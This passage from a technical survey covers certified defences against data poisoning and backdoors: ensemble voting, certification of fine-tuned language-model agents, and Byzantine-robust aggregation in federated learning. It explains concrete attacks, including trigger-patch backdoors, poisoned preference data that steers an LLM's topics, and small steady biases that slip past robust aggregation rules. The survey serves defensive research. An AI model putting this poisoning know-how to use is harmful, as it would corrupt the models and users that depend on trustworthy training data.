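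Like partition voting, bagging does not account for triggers on the test input. *BagFlip*, by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, therefore combines bagging with noise. For each model, it draws a bag and changes each pixel in the bag and the test input to a different random value with a fixed probability. It can also randomise the labels. The 1,000 models trained this way then vote on the prediction.

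Like RAB, the method bases its certificate on the worst training procedure that would produce the observed votes. There are too many possible noisy bags to consider individually, so Zhang and colleagues group them by how many poisoned examples they contain and how much better their values match the clean data than the poisoned data. The ratio of a bag's probability under the clean data to its probability under the poisoned data is the same for every bag in a group, so the calculation needs only the groups. Ignoring bags with improbably many poisoned examples further cuts the preparation time on MNIST from 85 hours to two. Training the 1,000 models takes about 16 hours.

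The budget limits how many examples the attacker may poison and how many pixels the attacker may change in each one and in the test input. The published backdoor results allow a single pixel. The table shows the percentage of test images with certified correct answers for BagFlip, at the higher of two noise levels, and for RAB.

| Task | Share of training set poisoned | RAB | BagFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
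| Handwritten zeros and ones | 0% | 74.4 | 98.0 |
| Handwritten zeros and ones | 1.5% | 0 | 95.8 |
| Handwritten zeros and ones | 3.0% | 0 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-10 airplanes and birds | 0% | 0 | 41.0 |
| CIFAR-10 airplanes and birds | 0.1% | 0 | 34.6 |
| CIFAR-10 airplanes and birds | 0.2% | 0 | 29.2 |

In the rows with no poison, the attacker may still change a pixel of the test image. The improvement over RAB is large, but these are two-class tasks with tiny triggers. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and on the malware data, Zhang and colleagues found that BagFlip's backdoor certificates covered almost no poisoned examples, because those datasets could not withstand as much noise. The white square also changes nine pixels, and the attacker changes the label too. Some of BagFlip's certificates cover labels, but with a budget of one change per example, they allow a changed pixel or a changed label,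 not both.

PECAN certified more predictions than BagFlip on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the malware data under the same one-feature budget. It adds no noise to the training data. It can also reuse the same models indefinitely, whereas BagFlip guarantees its error rate only for a fixed number of predictions.

Finite aggregation, another extension of partition voting, splits the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several models in a fixed pattern. Each poisoned example then reaches several models, but there are more models in total, and two poisoned examples may reach the same one. The attacker wastes some effort on these overlaps, which improves the certificate. Run-off election instead improves the certificate by adding a second round of voting.

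### How much poison any defence can tolerate

All these methods certify few changes on CIFAR-10, and *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a reason. It conjectures that if the most efficient learning method needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input accurately, then no defence can tolerate more than $N/n$ poisoned examples, up to a constant factor, in a training set of $N$. The conjecture assumes the attacker knows how the clean data are distributed and can both insert and delete examples.

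The argument uses two possible worlds whose data are nearly the same but which require different answers for one test input. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the two data distributions, which is the share of examples that would have to differ. A learner needs on the order of $1/\delta$ clean examples to tell the worlds apart, because a smaller sample will usually look the same in both. An attacker can make $N$ examples from one world look exactly like $N$ from the other by changing $\delta N$ of them on average. If $n$ is about $1/\delta$, the attacker needs about $N/n$ changes.

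Wang and colleagues prove that this relationship holds in three simplified settings:

- Each class has exactly one input, so the learner only has to match inputs with labels.
- The labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner has to memorise each one.
- The examples of each class form a round Gaussian cloud.

For real images it remains a conjecture.

If it is true, partition voting is close to the best possible defence against a worst-case attacker. The defender makes each part just large enough to learn from, which gives $N/n$ models, and the vote tolerates changes to a constant fraction of them. In the vote of 140 to 60, the winner leads by 32% of the 250 models, and the certificate covers half of that, or 40 changes.

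A better defence therefore requires a learning method that needs less data. Wang and colleagues tested this with stronger data augmentation, which creates more varied copies of each training image. On CIFAR-10, their models reached the same accuracy with half as much data, so the researchers could train twice as many models, and the certificates roughly doubled. On road signs, the certificates more than tripled. By the same reasoning, tolerating the 1,000 changes in the running example would require a method that learns CIFAR-10 from roughly 50 images. A pretrained model might come close, but the defender would have to trust its pretraining data.

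The conjecture limits what a defence can guarantee against every attack. A filter might still remove the 500 white squares, which are far from the worst attack that 500 images allow.

A defender can also benefit from a larger dataset. If $n$ stays the same, a dataset ten times as large supports ten times as many models and tolerates ten times as many poisoned examples. Ordinary training had no such benefit in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, where 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor at every dataset size.

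### A test with a thousand classes

Wang and Feizi tried partition voting on ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They made each network narrower as the number of networks grew, since a network that learns from less data can be smaller. Training 16 such networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-size network. Classifying all 50,000 test images took up to two minutes instead of about 15 seconds.

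They also replaced the sum of pixel values with a randomly weighted sum, which makes it harder for an attacker to choose which model a poisoned picture reaches. The certificate does not depend on this change, because it already assumes the worst possible placement of poisoned pictures.

Accuracy fell from 52.5% with one network to 35.9% with three and 18.3% with 16. Sixteen networks can tolerate at most eight changes, or four altered images, so the defender gives up about two thirds of the accuracy for that protection. Accuracy fell less, from 97.0% to 83.2%, when an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the ensemble's 100 best guesses out of 1,000.

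In practice, voting weakened attacks well beyond what it could certify. Wang and Feizi put a black square in the centre of some training images and changed their labels to the target class. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | One network | Vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3 | 22.5 |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 128 | 95.0 | 83.5 |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 1,281 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
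| One pixel | 1,281 | 67.4 | 0.4 |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 80.9 | 2.1 |

Wang and Feizi attribute this to what they call poisoning overfitting. Splitting the data leaves each model with the same percentage of poisoned images but far fewer of them, so an attack that needs a certain number of examples can fail on every part. With 1,281 poisoned images, each of the 16 models sees about 80, which is enough to learn a large square trigger but too few to learn a single-pixel one. The benefit depends on how easily a network learns the trigger, which the defender does not know.

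### Bounding every model that training could produce

A defender can also keep the data together and calculate how far an attacker could have pushed the training run. Abstract Gradient Training, the method that Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, developed, tracks a lower limit $\theta_L$ and an upper limit $\theta_U$ for every parameter of the network. Before training, the two limits are equal. For each batch, the defender then does the following:

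1. Updates the parameters in the ordinary way.
2. Works out the range of gradients that each example could produce, given any parameters between the current limits and any change that the attacker is allowed to make.
3. Assumes that the attacker altered the $n$ examples with the greatest possible effect, and adds up the ranges to get limits $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$ on the average gradient.
4. Widens the parameter limits accordingly, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate:

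$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \alpha\,\Delta_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \alpha\,\Delta_L.$$

When training ends, the limits contain every model that it could have produced under the assumed attack. The defender can then use verification methods to bound the worst behaviour of any model within these limits, including the highest possible success rate of a backdoor. The poison budget may restrict the size of each change, or it may allow arbitrary insertions and deletions. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training has to clip each gradient, because otherwise one example could move the parameters by any amount.

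Unlike partition voting, this method trains the model on all the data, and it changes the training procedure only by clipping gradients. But its limits on the parameters widen very quickly. Suppose a batch has 100 examples, the attacker may alter one of them, and clipping keeps every gradient value between −1 and 1. The attacker can shift the average gradient by at most 0.02, which moves a parameter by at most 0.002 when the learning rate is 0.1. Over 1,000 batches, these shifts can add up to 2, which is much larger than most weights in a trained network. The actual limits widen even faster, because wider parameter limits allow a wider range of gradients in the next batch.

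Some of this growth is an artefact of the calculation. Sosnin and colleagues choose the worst $n$ examples separately for every parameter, but a real attacker has to use the same examples for all of them. The limits are therefore valid but can be much too wide.

This restricts the method to small models. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) write in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that researchers had tested it only on small multi-layer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network. They add that the method's bounds become meaningless after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes. FullCert, a related method from 2024, also bounds the training run and then allows for changes to the test input.

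Mixed-integer programming can give exact answers instead of loose limits. It describes the attacker's choices as a system of equations in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and a solver searches for the worst case. The search can take exponentially long. LabelCert uses this method to certify very wide networks against false labels, but according to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, it is practical only for a few hundred training examples.

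### Using what each model can withstand

The partition certificate assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote, but a model trained on thousands of examples may withstand many more. *EnsembleCert*, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, uses this robustness when the attacker can change only labels.

Levine and Feizi had already adapted partition voting to attacks that change only labels. Because the images are trustworthy in these attacks, all the models can share features learned from the whole dataset without labels. Each model needs labels only from its own part of the data, so a false label affects only one model. With 1,000 models, this version had 89% clean accuracy and certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 false labels, compared with 175 for Rosenfeld and colleagues' earlier noise method.

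EnsembleCert calculates how many labels an attacker would have to flip to make each model choose each class. It then finds the combination of models that would change the ensemble's prediction with the fewest flips. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which a computer can solve quickly at this scale. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and the winning class also wins ties. The ordinary certificate covers three flips. If it takes 40 flips to change the vote of each model that chose the winning class, the attacker needs 160 flips to convert the required four models, so the new certificate covers 159.

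Mohgaonkar and colleagues find the number of flips per model by using extremely wide networks, whose training gives the same result as a simpler method based on similarities between images. In one version, each training label adds a fixed amount to a test image's score. With two classes, the attacker then does best by flipping the labels with the largest contributions until the prediction changes, so the number of flips needed is easy to calculate.

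On CIFAR-10, with one strongly regularised type of model, the method certified a median of 219 flips with ten parts, 26.5% more than the 173 it certified with 1,000 parts and a hundred times as many models. This shows that splitting the data finely can waste robustness that the individual models already have, though the comparison holds only for this type of model. Levine and Feizi's median of 392 flips is still higher, even though they included all test images and Mohgaonkar and colleagues counted only correctly classified ones.

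A single wide model trained on the whole dataset certified some CIFAR-10 images against up to 1,000 label flips. Under the old assumption, a vote among 1,000 models could certify against at most half as many. The equivalence is exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for ordinary ones. EnsembleCert covers the label-only attacks that RAB's norm-based certificate misses, but it does not cover the running example, where the attacker also paints a square on each image.

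### Certifying generated text

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and each choice affects later ones, so it is hard to certify that poisoning cannot change any token. Such a guarantee is also often unnecessary, since an answer that begins "To clean the surface" is no more dangerous than one that begins "You should clean the surface". In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore distinguish stability, which means that an attacker within the budget cannot change the output at all, from validity, which means that the attacker cannot make the ensemble produce a particular harmful output.

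Targeted Partition Aggregation certifies validity by splitting the fine-tuning data among several models, which vote on each token, and calculating the fewest votes an attacker would have to change to make a chosen harmful token win. Suppose 20 models cast nine votes for "You", eight for "To", one for a harmful token and two for others. Moving one vote from "You" to "To" puts "To" ahead, so the first word has no certified stability. To make the harmful token win, the attacker has to take votes from both leaders. Five changes bring all three tokens level at six votes, and the attacker needs a sixth change to win.

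To certify a longer passage, the defender repeats the certification for every token, assuming that the attacker has already produced the harmful text up to that point, and takes the smallest result. All models have to vote on each token before any of them can generate the next. The models can instead each write a whole phrase and vote on the phrases, which is faster, but small differences in wording split the votes and weaken the certificate.

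Ghitu and Wicker tested the method on an AI agent that had to choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each part. For the median request, an attacker would need at least 249 insertions or deletions, 0.5% of the dataset, to make the agent produce a different valid tool call. The highest possible figure with 500 models is 250. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The certificate applies equally to right and wrong choices, and it covers only the fine-tuning data.

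Training all 500 models took less than two hours on one GPU, but answering one request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. A defender with enough hardware could avoid the delay by running the models in parallel. Fine-tuning only the last three layers lets the models share the rest of the computation. This made answers up to six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes.

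Certificates were much smaller for models trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, where the researchers split the training data into only 20 parts. Against nine changes to that data, ordinary partition voting certified the first token as stable for 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. Run-off election raised this to 42% to 62%. The validity certificate ruled out a given harmful first token for 26% to 55% of prompts.

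A collective certificate bounds how many prompts in a batch of 100 the attacker can affect at once. Using one raised the validity figures to between 93% and 99%. It is useful against an attacker who wants to corrupt many answers, but it does not identify which prompts are safe.

Ghitu and Wicker also ran an attack far beyond any of these budgets, altering 10% of the preference data to make the model bring a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, into its answers. Where the attack worked best, it succeeded 40% to 49% of the time against a single model. It never succeeded more than 6% of the time against the 20-model ensemble. No certificate covers this result, because every part of the data contained poisoned examples. A different attack might still work after the data is split, as with the one-pixel trigger on ImageNet.

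The paper lists triggered backdoors as an open problem. Its certificates compare ensembles on the same prompt, so they guarantee the answer that cleanly trained models would give to a prompt that still contains the trigger phrase. PECAN guarantees the answer for an image without its trigger. To do the same for prompts, the defender would have to verify each language model against every phrase an attacker might insert.

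## Choosing a rule for combining updates from untrusted participants

The defences described so far require access to the training data. In federated learning, the server sees only the participants' updates, but it can combine them with a robust aggregation rule instead of averaging them.

### Why one update can ruin an average

In the simplest kind of federated round, each honest participant returns the gradient of the loss on some of its own examples, computed at the current parameters $\theta_{t-1}$. The server combines the updates $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from all $n$ participants with a rule $F$ and takes a step with learning rate $\gamma$:

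$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \gamma\,F(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

To save communication, participants often train for several steps and return the total change instead.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single Byzantine participant can completely control the result if the combining rule $F$ is an average, or any other weighted sum that gives everyone some weight. To make the average of $n$ updates equal $U$, the attacker sends $nU$ minus the sum of the other updates. For example, if eight honest values add up to 8 and the attacker wants an average of −5, it sends −53. An attacker who doesn't know the other updates can't set the average exactly, but sending a huge number will still wreck the model.

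A server could instead pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This stops one attacker but not two, because one can send a very distant vector that moves the centre of all the updates away from the honest ones, and the other can send an update at that new centre, which the server then picks. Another option is to find the most tightly packed group of $n-f$ updates, where $f$ is the number of Byzantine participants the server allows for. That resists distant vectors, but with 100 participants and $f=10$ there are about 17 trillion groups to check.

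### The main rules

**Krum**, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbours only. If $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $x_i$, Krum returns the update with the lowest score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2 .$$

Distant decoys no longer matter, because they aren't among the nearest neighbours of any other update. **Multi-Krum** averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, so it uses more of the honest participants' work.

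Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The **coordinate-wise median** takes the median of the $n$ proposed values for each parameter. The **trimmed mean** sorts these values, drops the $f$ smallest and the $f$ largest, and averages the rest:

$$\frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f} x_{(j)},$$

where $x_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th smallest value.

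The **geometric median** is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates,

$$\arg\min_y \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert y-x_i\rVert .$$

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Because the distances are not squared, a distant update has no more influence than a near one. No formula gives the geometric median directly, so *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) approximates it with the smoothed Weiszfeld algorithm, which repeatedly takes a weighted average of the updates, giving less weight to those far from the current estimate.

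**Bulyan** addresses a weakness of rules based on distance. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates typically differ by 0.1 in each. The distance between two honest updates is then about $0.1\times\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=100$, so an attacker can put a change of nearly 100 into one parameter and still look like a normal neighbour. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) argues that proofs of convergence are therefore not enough, since training can converge to a bad model. Bulyan first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ updates. For each parameter $k$, it then averages the $n-4f$ selected values closest to their median:

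$$[\text{Bulyan}]_k=\frac{1}{n-4f}\sum_{x\in M_k}[x]_k ,$$

where $M_k$ is the set of updates that supply those values.

The table shows how many Byzantine participants each rule tolerates and how its computing cost grows with $n$ and the number of parameters $d$.

| Rule | Condition | Most tolerated among 100 | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, Multi-Krum | $2f+2<n$ | 48 | $dn^2$ |
| Coordinate-wise median | $2f<n$ | 49 | $dn$ |
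| Trimmed mean | $2f<n$ | 49 | $dn\log n$ |
| Geometric median, to accuracy $\epsilon$ | $2f<n$ | 49 | $dn+d/\epsilon^2$ |
| Bulyan | $n\ge 4f+3$ | 24 | $dn^2$ |

Slightly modified versions of Krum and Multi-Krum also work whenever $2f<n$. No rule can tolerate a larger share of malicious participants, because when half are malicious, the server cannot identify which half is honest.

The condition must hold in every round. If a fifth of a large population is Byzantine and the server picks ten participants at random each round, at least half of them will be Byzantine in about 3% of rounds. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) used every participant in every round to avoid this problem.

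These rules compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by computing an approximate median from counts alone. Small committees of participants use cryptography to count how many values lie at or below some number $p$, with a little noise added for privacy. If the count is less than a majority, the median is above $p$; otherwise it is at or below $p$. Each count halves the range left to search. The protocol needs no central server and tolerates almost a quarter of participants being Byzantine. Touat and colleagues tested it with up to a million participants, and the busiest participant sent nearly a thousand times less data than under the closest competing method.

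### One parameter, nine participants

Suppose seven honest participants propose the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, so the honest average is 1.0. Two Byzantine participants either both send 100 or both send 1.2.

| Rule, with $f=2$ | Attackers send 100 | Attackers send 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 23 | 1.04 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Median (also the geometric median here) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
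| Krum | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=7$ | 1.0 | 1.06 |

When the attackers send 100, the trimmed mean drops both of their values, but it also drops 0.8 and 0.9. The remaining values are 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.06. The same five values remain when the attackers send 1.2, and in that case the plain mean is closer to the truth. The two attackers can move the trimmed mean by at most 0.06 in either direction.

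Krum does worst against the modest attack. With three values at 1.2, the honest value 1.1 has five neighbours at a distance of 0.1 and a score of 0.05, while each 1.0 has a score of 0.06. Krum returns 1.1 because it has the lowest score, so the attackers have in effect chosen which honest value it returns. The median stays at 1.0 only because three honest participants happen to agree on it. Nine participants are too few for Bulyan, which needs eleven to tolerate two attackers.

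### A common measure of robustness

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, compare rules by a single number, $\kappa$. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for all possible updates and every group $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average of the group. The left side is the squared error if $S$ is the honest group, and the sum on the right measures how much that group disagrees. The inequality must hold for every group because the server doesn't know which one is honest. In the nine-participant example, the honest spread is about 0.0143 and the trimmed mean's squared error is 0.0036, or a quarter of the spread. The proven worst case for the trimmed mean is 3.36 times the spread.

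No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. For example, let $n=9$ and $f=2$, and suppose seven participants send 0 and two send 1. If the two that sent 1 are Byzantine, the honest participants all agree, so the rule must return 0. If two of the participants that sent 0 are Byzantine instead, the honest values are five zeros and two ones, with an average of 2/7 and a spread of 10/49. The server receives the same nine numbers in both cases, so it still returns 0. Its squared error is then 4/49, which is 0.4 times the spread and equals the bound $f/(n-2f)$.

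Allouah and colleagues then prove what $\kappa$ means for training. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}$ be the average loss of the honest participants, and let $G^2$ be an upper limit on the spread of their gradients. If the loss is smooth, with smoothness constant $L$, then after $T$ rounds the server can output a model $\hat\theta$ with

$$\lVert\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(\hat\theta)\rVert^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*\big)}{T},$$

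where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss. The last term shrinks as training continues, but $4\kappa G^2$ doesn't. Training therefore reaches a point where the honest loss is nearly flat, which for a neural network need not be the best model.

When participants all draw their data from the same source, this floor can be very low. Yin and colleagues showed that for strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses, the trimmed mean's error is at most of order

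$$\frac{f/n}{\sqrt{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

if each of the $n$ participants holds $m$ examples, and that no algorithm can do substantially better. With 100 participants, 10,000 examples each and ten attackers, both terms are 0.001. The attackers thus roughly double the error that comes from having limited data.

### Two results from 2026

Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum. In *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues give what they describe as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a similar property for a slightly modified version. The 2026 paper defines $\kappa^*$ as the smallest valid $\kappa$ for a rule and proves upper and lower bounds on it. The table shows the upper bounds for 100 participants, ten of them attackers, where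 $a = f/(n-2f) = 0.125$.

| Rule | Upper limit on $\kappa^*$ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $6a(1+a)$ | 0.84 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=n-f$ | $(1+a)\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{2f}{n-f}}+\tfrac{f}{n-f}\Big)^2$ | 2.6 |
| Median, geometric median | $4(1+a)^2$ | 5.1 |
| Krum | $(\sqrt2+1)^2(1+a)$ | 6.6 |
| Lower bound for any rule | $a$ | 0.125 |

The earlier limit for Krum was 6.75, so the improvement is small. Bareilles and colleagues also found an example showing that Multi-Krum's $\kappa^*$ is at least $4a$ when fewer than a third of participants are Byzantine. With nine participants, two honest ones send −1, five send 0, and the two attackers send just under 1. The attackers are slightly closer to the zeros than the honest pair is, so Multi-Krum keeps the attackers and discards the pair. It returns about 2/7, while the honest average is −2/7. The trimmed mean returns 0,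 which halves the error.

The upper limit for Multi-Krum is probably loose when there are few attackers. The limit approaches 1 as $f$ falls to zero, but with no attackers and $m=n$, Multi-Krum is the mean and makes no error.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, treat the whole problem as ordinary gradient descent with slightly wrong gradients. They assume that the spread of the honest gradients is at most $G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}\rVert^2$, so participants may disagree more when the average gradient is large. A $\kappa$-robust rule then gives the server a gradient whose squared error is at most

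$$\kappa G^2+\kappa B^2\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}\rVert^2 .$$

Existing theorems about inexact gradients now apply directly, and they give the best possible error floor up to a constant factor. Under this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee anything once the Byzantine share exceeds $1/(B^2+2)$. This limit is one half when $B=0$ but a tenth when $B^2=8$, so the familiar condition $2f<n$ can be far too weak.

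The same approach led to a faster training method. Gradient descent needs a number of rounds that grows with the condition number, the ratio of the loss's greatest curvature to its smallest, while the new method's rounds grow only with about the square root of the condition number. However, the new method tolerates fewer attackers in the worst case. With a condition number of 100, the tolerated share is on the order of 0.1%, compared with 1% for ordinary gradient descent. These results assume convex losses, which neural networks do not have. A related method reduces communication by using an approximation of the honest participants' loss on the server, but a server without data may not be able to construct one.

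### When honest participants disagree

An unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest participant with unusual data, such as a hospital that treats a rare disease. The server can't distinguish the two cases, so the error floor rises with $G^2$. Suppose four honest participants send −1, four send 1, and a single attacker also sends 1. The honest average is 0, but the median of all nine updates is 1, and their trimmed mean with $f=1$ is 1/7.

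Robust rules can fail this way even without an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained networks on handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, with different participants holding different digits. They also designed a mimic attack, in which every Byzantine participant copies the same honest one. The copied updates are genuine, so no filter can identify them as false, but they give that participant's data too much weight. The table shows test accuracy in percent. The first two columns of results are for unbalanced data with no attackers, and the last two are for balanced data with 5 of 25 participants mimicking.

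| Rule | No attackers | With bucketing | Mimic attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

With no attackers present, Krum and the two medians learned mostly the two or three most common digits. Centred clipping, which shortens any update too far from the server's current guess of the average, did as well as the mean. However, the right clipping distance depends on how much the honest participants' updates vary, which the server doesn't know.

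Bucketing randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. With groups of two, the averages of honest groups have half the variance of individual honest updates. But one attacker contaminates its whole group's average, so the share of contaminated inputs to the rule can double. With 25 participants and five attackers, groups of two give 13 averages, of which at most five are contaminated. Groups of three give only nine averages, so five contaminated ones could form a majority.

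Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues proposed, uses no random groups. It replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the robust rule. In the nine-participant example with attackers at 100, each honest value becomes 1.0, since its seven nearest values are exactly the honest ones. The attackers' values become about 29, and the trimmed mean now returns exactly 1.0 instead of 1.06. In general, mixing changes a rule's coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most

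$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

For Krum, this improves on the earlier guarantee only when less than about 10% of participants are Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues also measured a benefit above that share, with four Byzantine participants out of 17. They trained on handwritten digits, and the data differed greatly between participants. The table shows accuracy under the worst of five attacks. Training without attackers reached 98.0%.

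| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing helped the trimmed mean a lot, even though the rule's coefficient $\kappa$ was already close to the best possible without mixing. So $\kappa$, which measures the worst case, is a poor guide to how these rules rank in practice. The best result in the table is still 19 points below training without attackers.

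Momentum reduces a different source of disagreement, the noise from each participant's random batches. Each participant sends a running average of its gradients $g_t$ instead of the latest one:

$$m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)g_t .$$

With $\beta=0.9$, momentum averages roughly the last ten gradients. It matters most against attacks that add a small bias in the same direction every round. In one such attack, "A Little Is Enough", the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values and send a value within the normal range but off to one side. Averaging over several rounds reduces the honest noise but not the bias, which makes the bias harder to hide. Momentum can't remove lasting differences between participants' data, so Karimireddy and colleagues combine it with bucketing.

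The floor disappears if one model can fit every honest participant's data perfectly. All honest gradients are then zero at the best model, which corresponds to $G=0$. Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence to the optimum in this case, provided that $B^2$ is small enough for the given share of attackers. They consider the assumption realistic for large networks. But in experiments on real networks, Li, Ngai and Voigt compared eight robust rules under five attacks and found that all of them became much less accurate when participants' data differed.

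### When the plain mean does better

Some attacks hurt robust rules more than they hurt the mean. Suppose 5 of 25 participants send −0.5 times the average honest update. The mean of all 25 updates is then 70% of the honest average, so training slows down but still moves in the right direction. Li, Ngai and Voigt found that the same attack could reverse the direction of the combined update under several robust rules.

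*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves a more general result for attackers who only change labels. When participants' data differ enough, the mean's learning error is the smallest possible up to a constant factor, and robust rules cannot always match it. Three conditions make this possible:

- Poisoned participants compute their updates by the agreed procedure, using their false labels.
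- False labels can shift a participant's gradient only by a limited amount. The proof covers softmax regression, a simple classifier without hidden layers, where this limit always exists.
- Honest participants' gradients differ from one another by about as much as the poisoned ones differ from the honest average.

If each participant holds examples of only one digit, an honest participant with only sevens looks as unusual as one with false labels. A robust rule may discard the honest participant's update, while taking the mean keeps it but allows limited damage from the poisoned data.

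Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extend this to networks with no server, where participants exchange models with their neighbours. Their weighted mean uses weights that sum to one for each receiver and also for each sender, so everyone has the same total influence. They prove that its error does not depend on how the network is connected, whereas the error of robust rules does. With sufficiently different data, the weighted mean can win in three situations:

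- The poisoned share of the whole network is smaller than the largest poisoned share in any honest participant's neighbourhood.
- The honest participants would be disconnected without the poisoned ones.
- Honest participants have few links to one another, and some have many poisoned neighbours.

In one test by Peng and colleagues, ten participants each held examples of a single digit and one participant's labels were flipped, so the poisoned share was 10%. For an honest participant with only two neighbours, one of them poisoned, the local share is a third, counting the participant itself. The weighted mean stayed accurate on both networks tested, while five robust rules were much less accurate than it on one of the networks.

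A server's operator can rely on these results only if they have reason to believe that participants cannot alter their updates, for instance because participants run locked training software. If even one participant can send an arbitrary vector, the mean offers no protection. The results also concern attackers who want to reduce the model's overall accuracy, which is not the goal of a backdoor attack.

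### What the guarantee covers

All these proofs show that training reaches a point where the average loss on honest participants' data is almost flat or, for convex losses, almost as low as possible. Honest data contain hardly any triggered inputs, so a model can satisfy the guarantee and still output "airplane" for every image of a frog with a white square. Karimireddy and colleagues aim only for overall accuracy and describe targeted backdoors as an open problem.

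The small bias that a robust rule leaves behind can matter more for a backdoor than for ordinary accuracy. If attackers push a parameter in a direction that harms the normal task, honest gradients push it back in later rounds, but if the parameter affects only triggered inputs, the shifts add up uncorrected. Suppose the honest values for such a parameter are centred on 0 with the same spread as in the nine-participant example. Two attackers can then shift the trimmed mean by 0.06 in every round. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter moves by 6 over 1,000 rounds, which is far more than the size of a typical weight.

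## Limiting backdoors that pass robust aggregation

A robust aggregation rule limits how far attackers can move the combined update in one round, but a backdoor needs very little movement per round if the movement is always in the same direction.

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, show that a standard rule, the coordinate-wise median, can fail completely. They trained a classifier on pictures of clothing. A tenth of the participants added a small plus sign to half of their sandal pictures and relabelled these "sneaker", but otherwise trained as instructed. With either the median or plain averaging, the finished model classified every sandal with a plus sign as a sneaker. With the median, its clean accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 93.5% without an attack.

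### Why a small, steady push is enough

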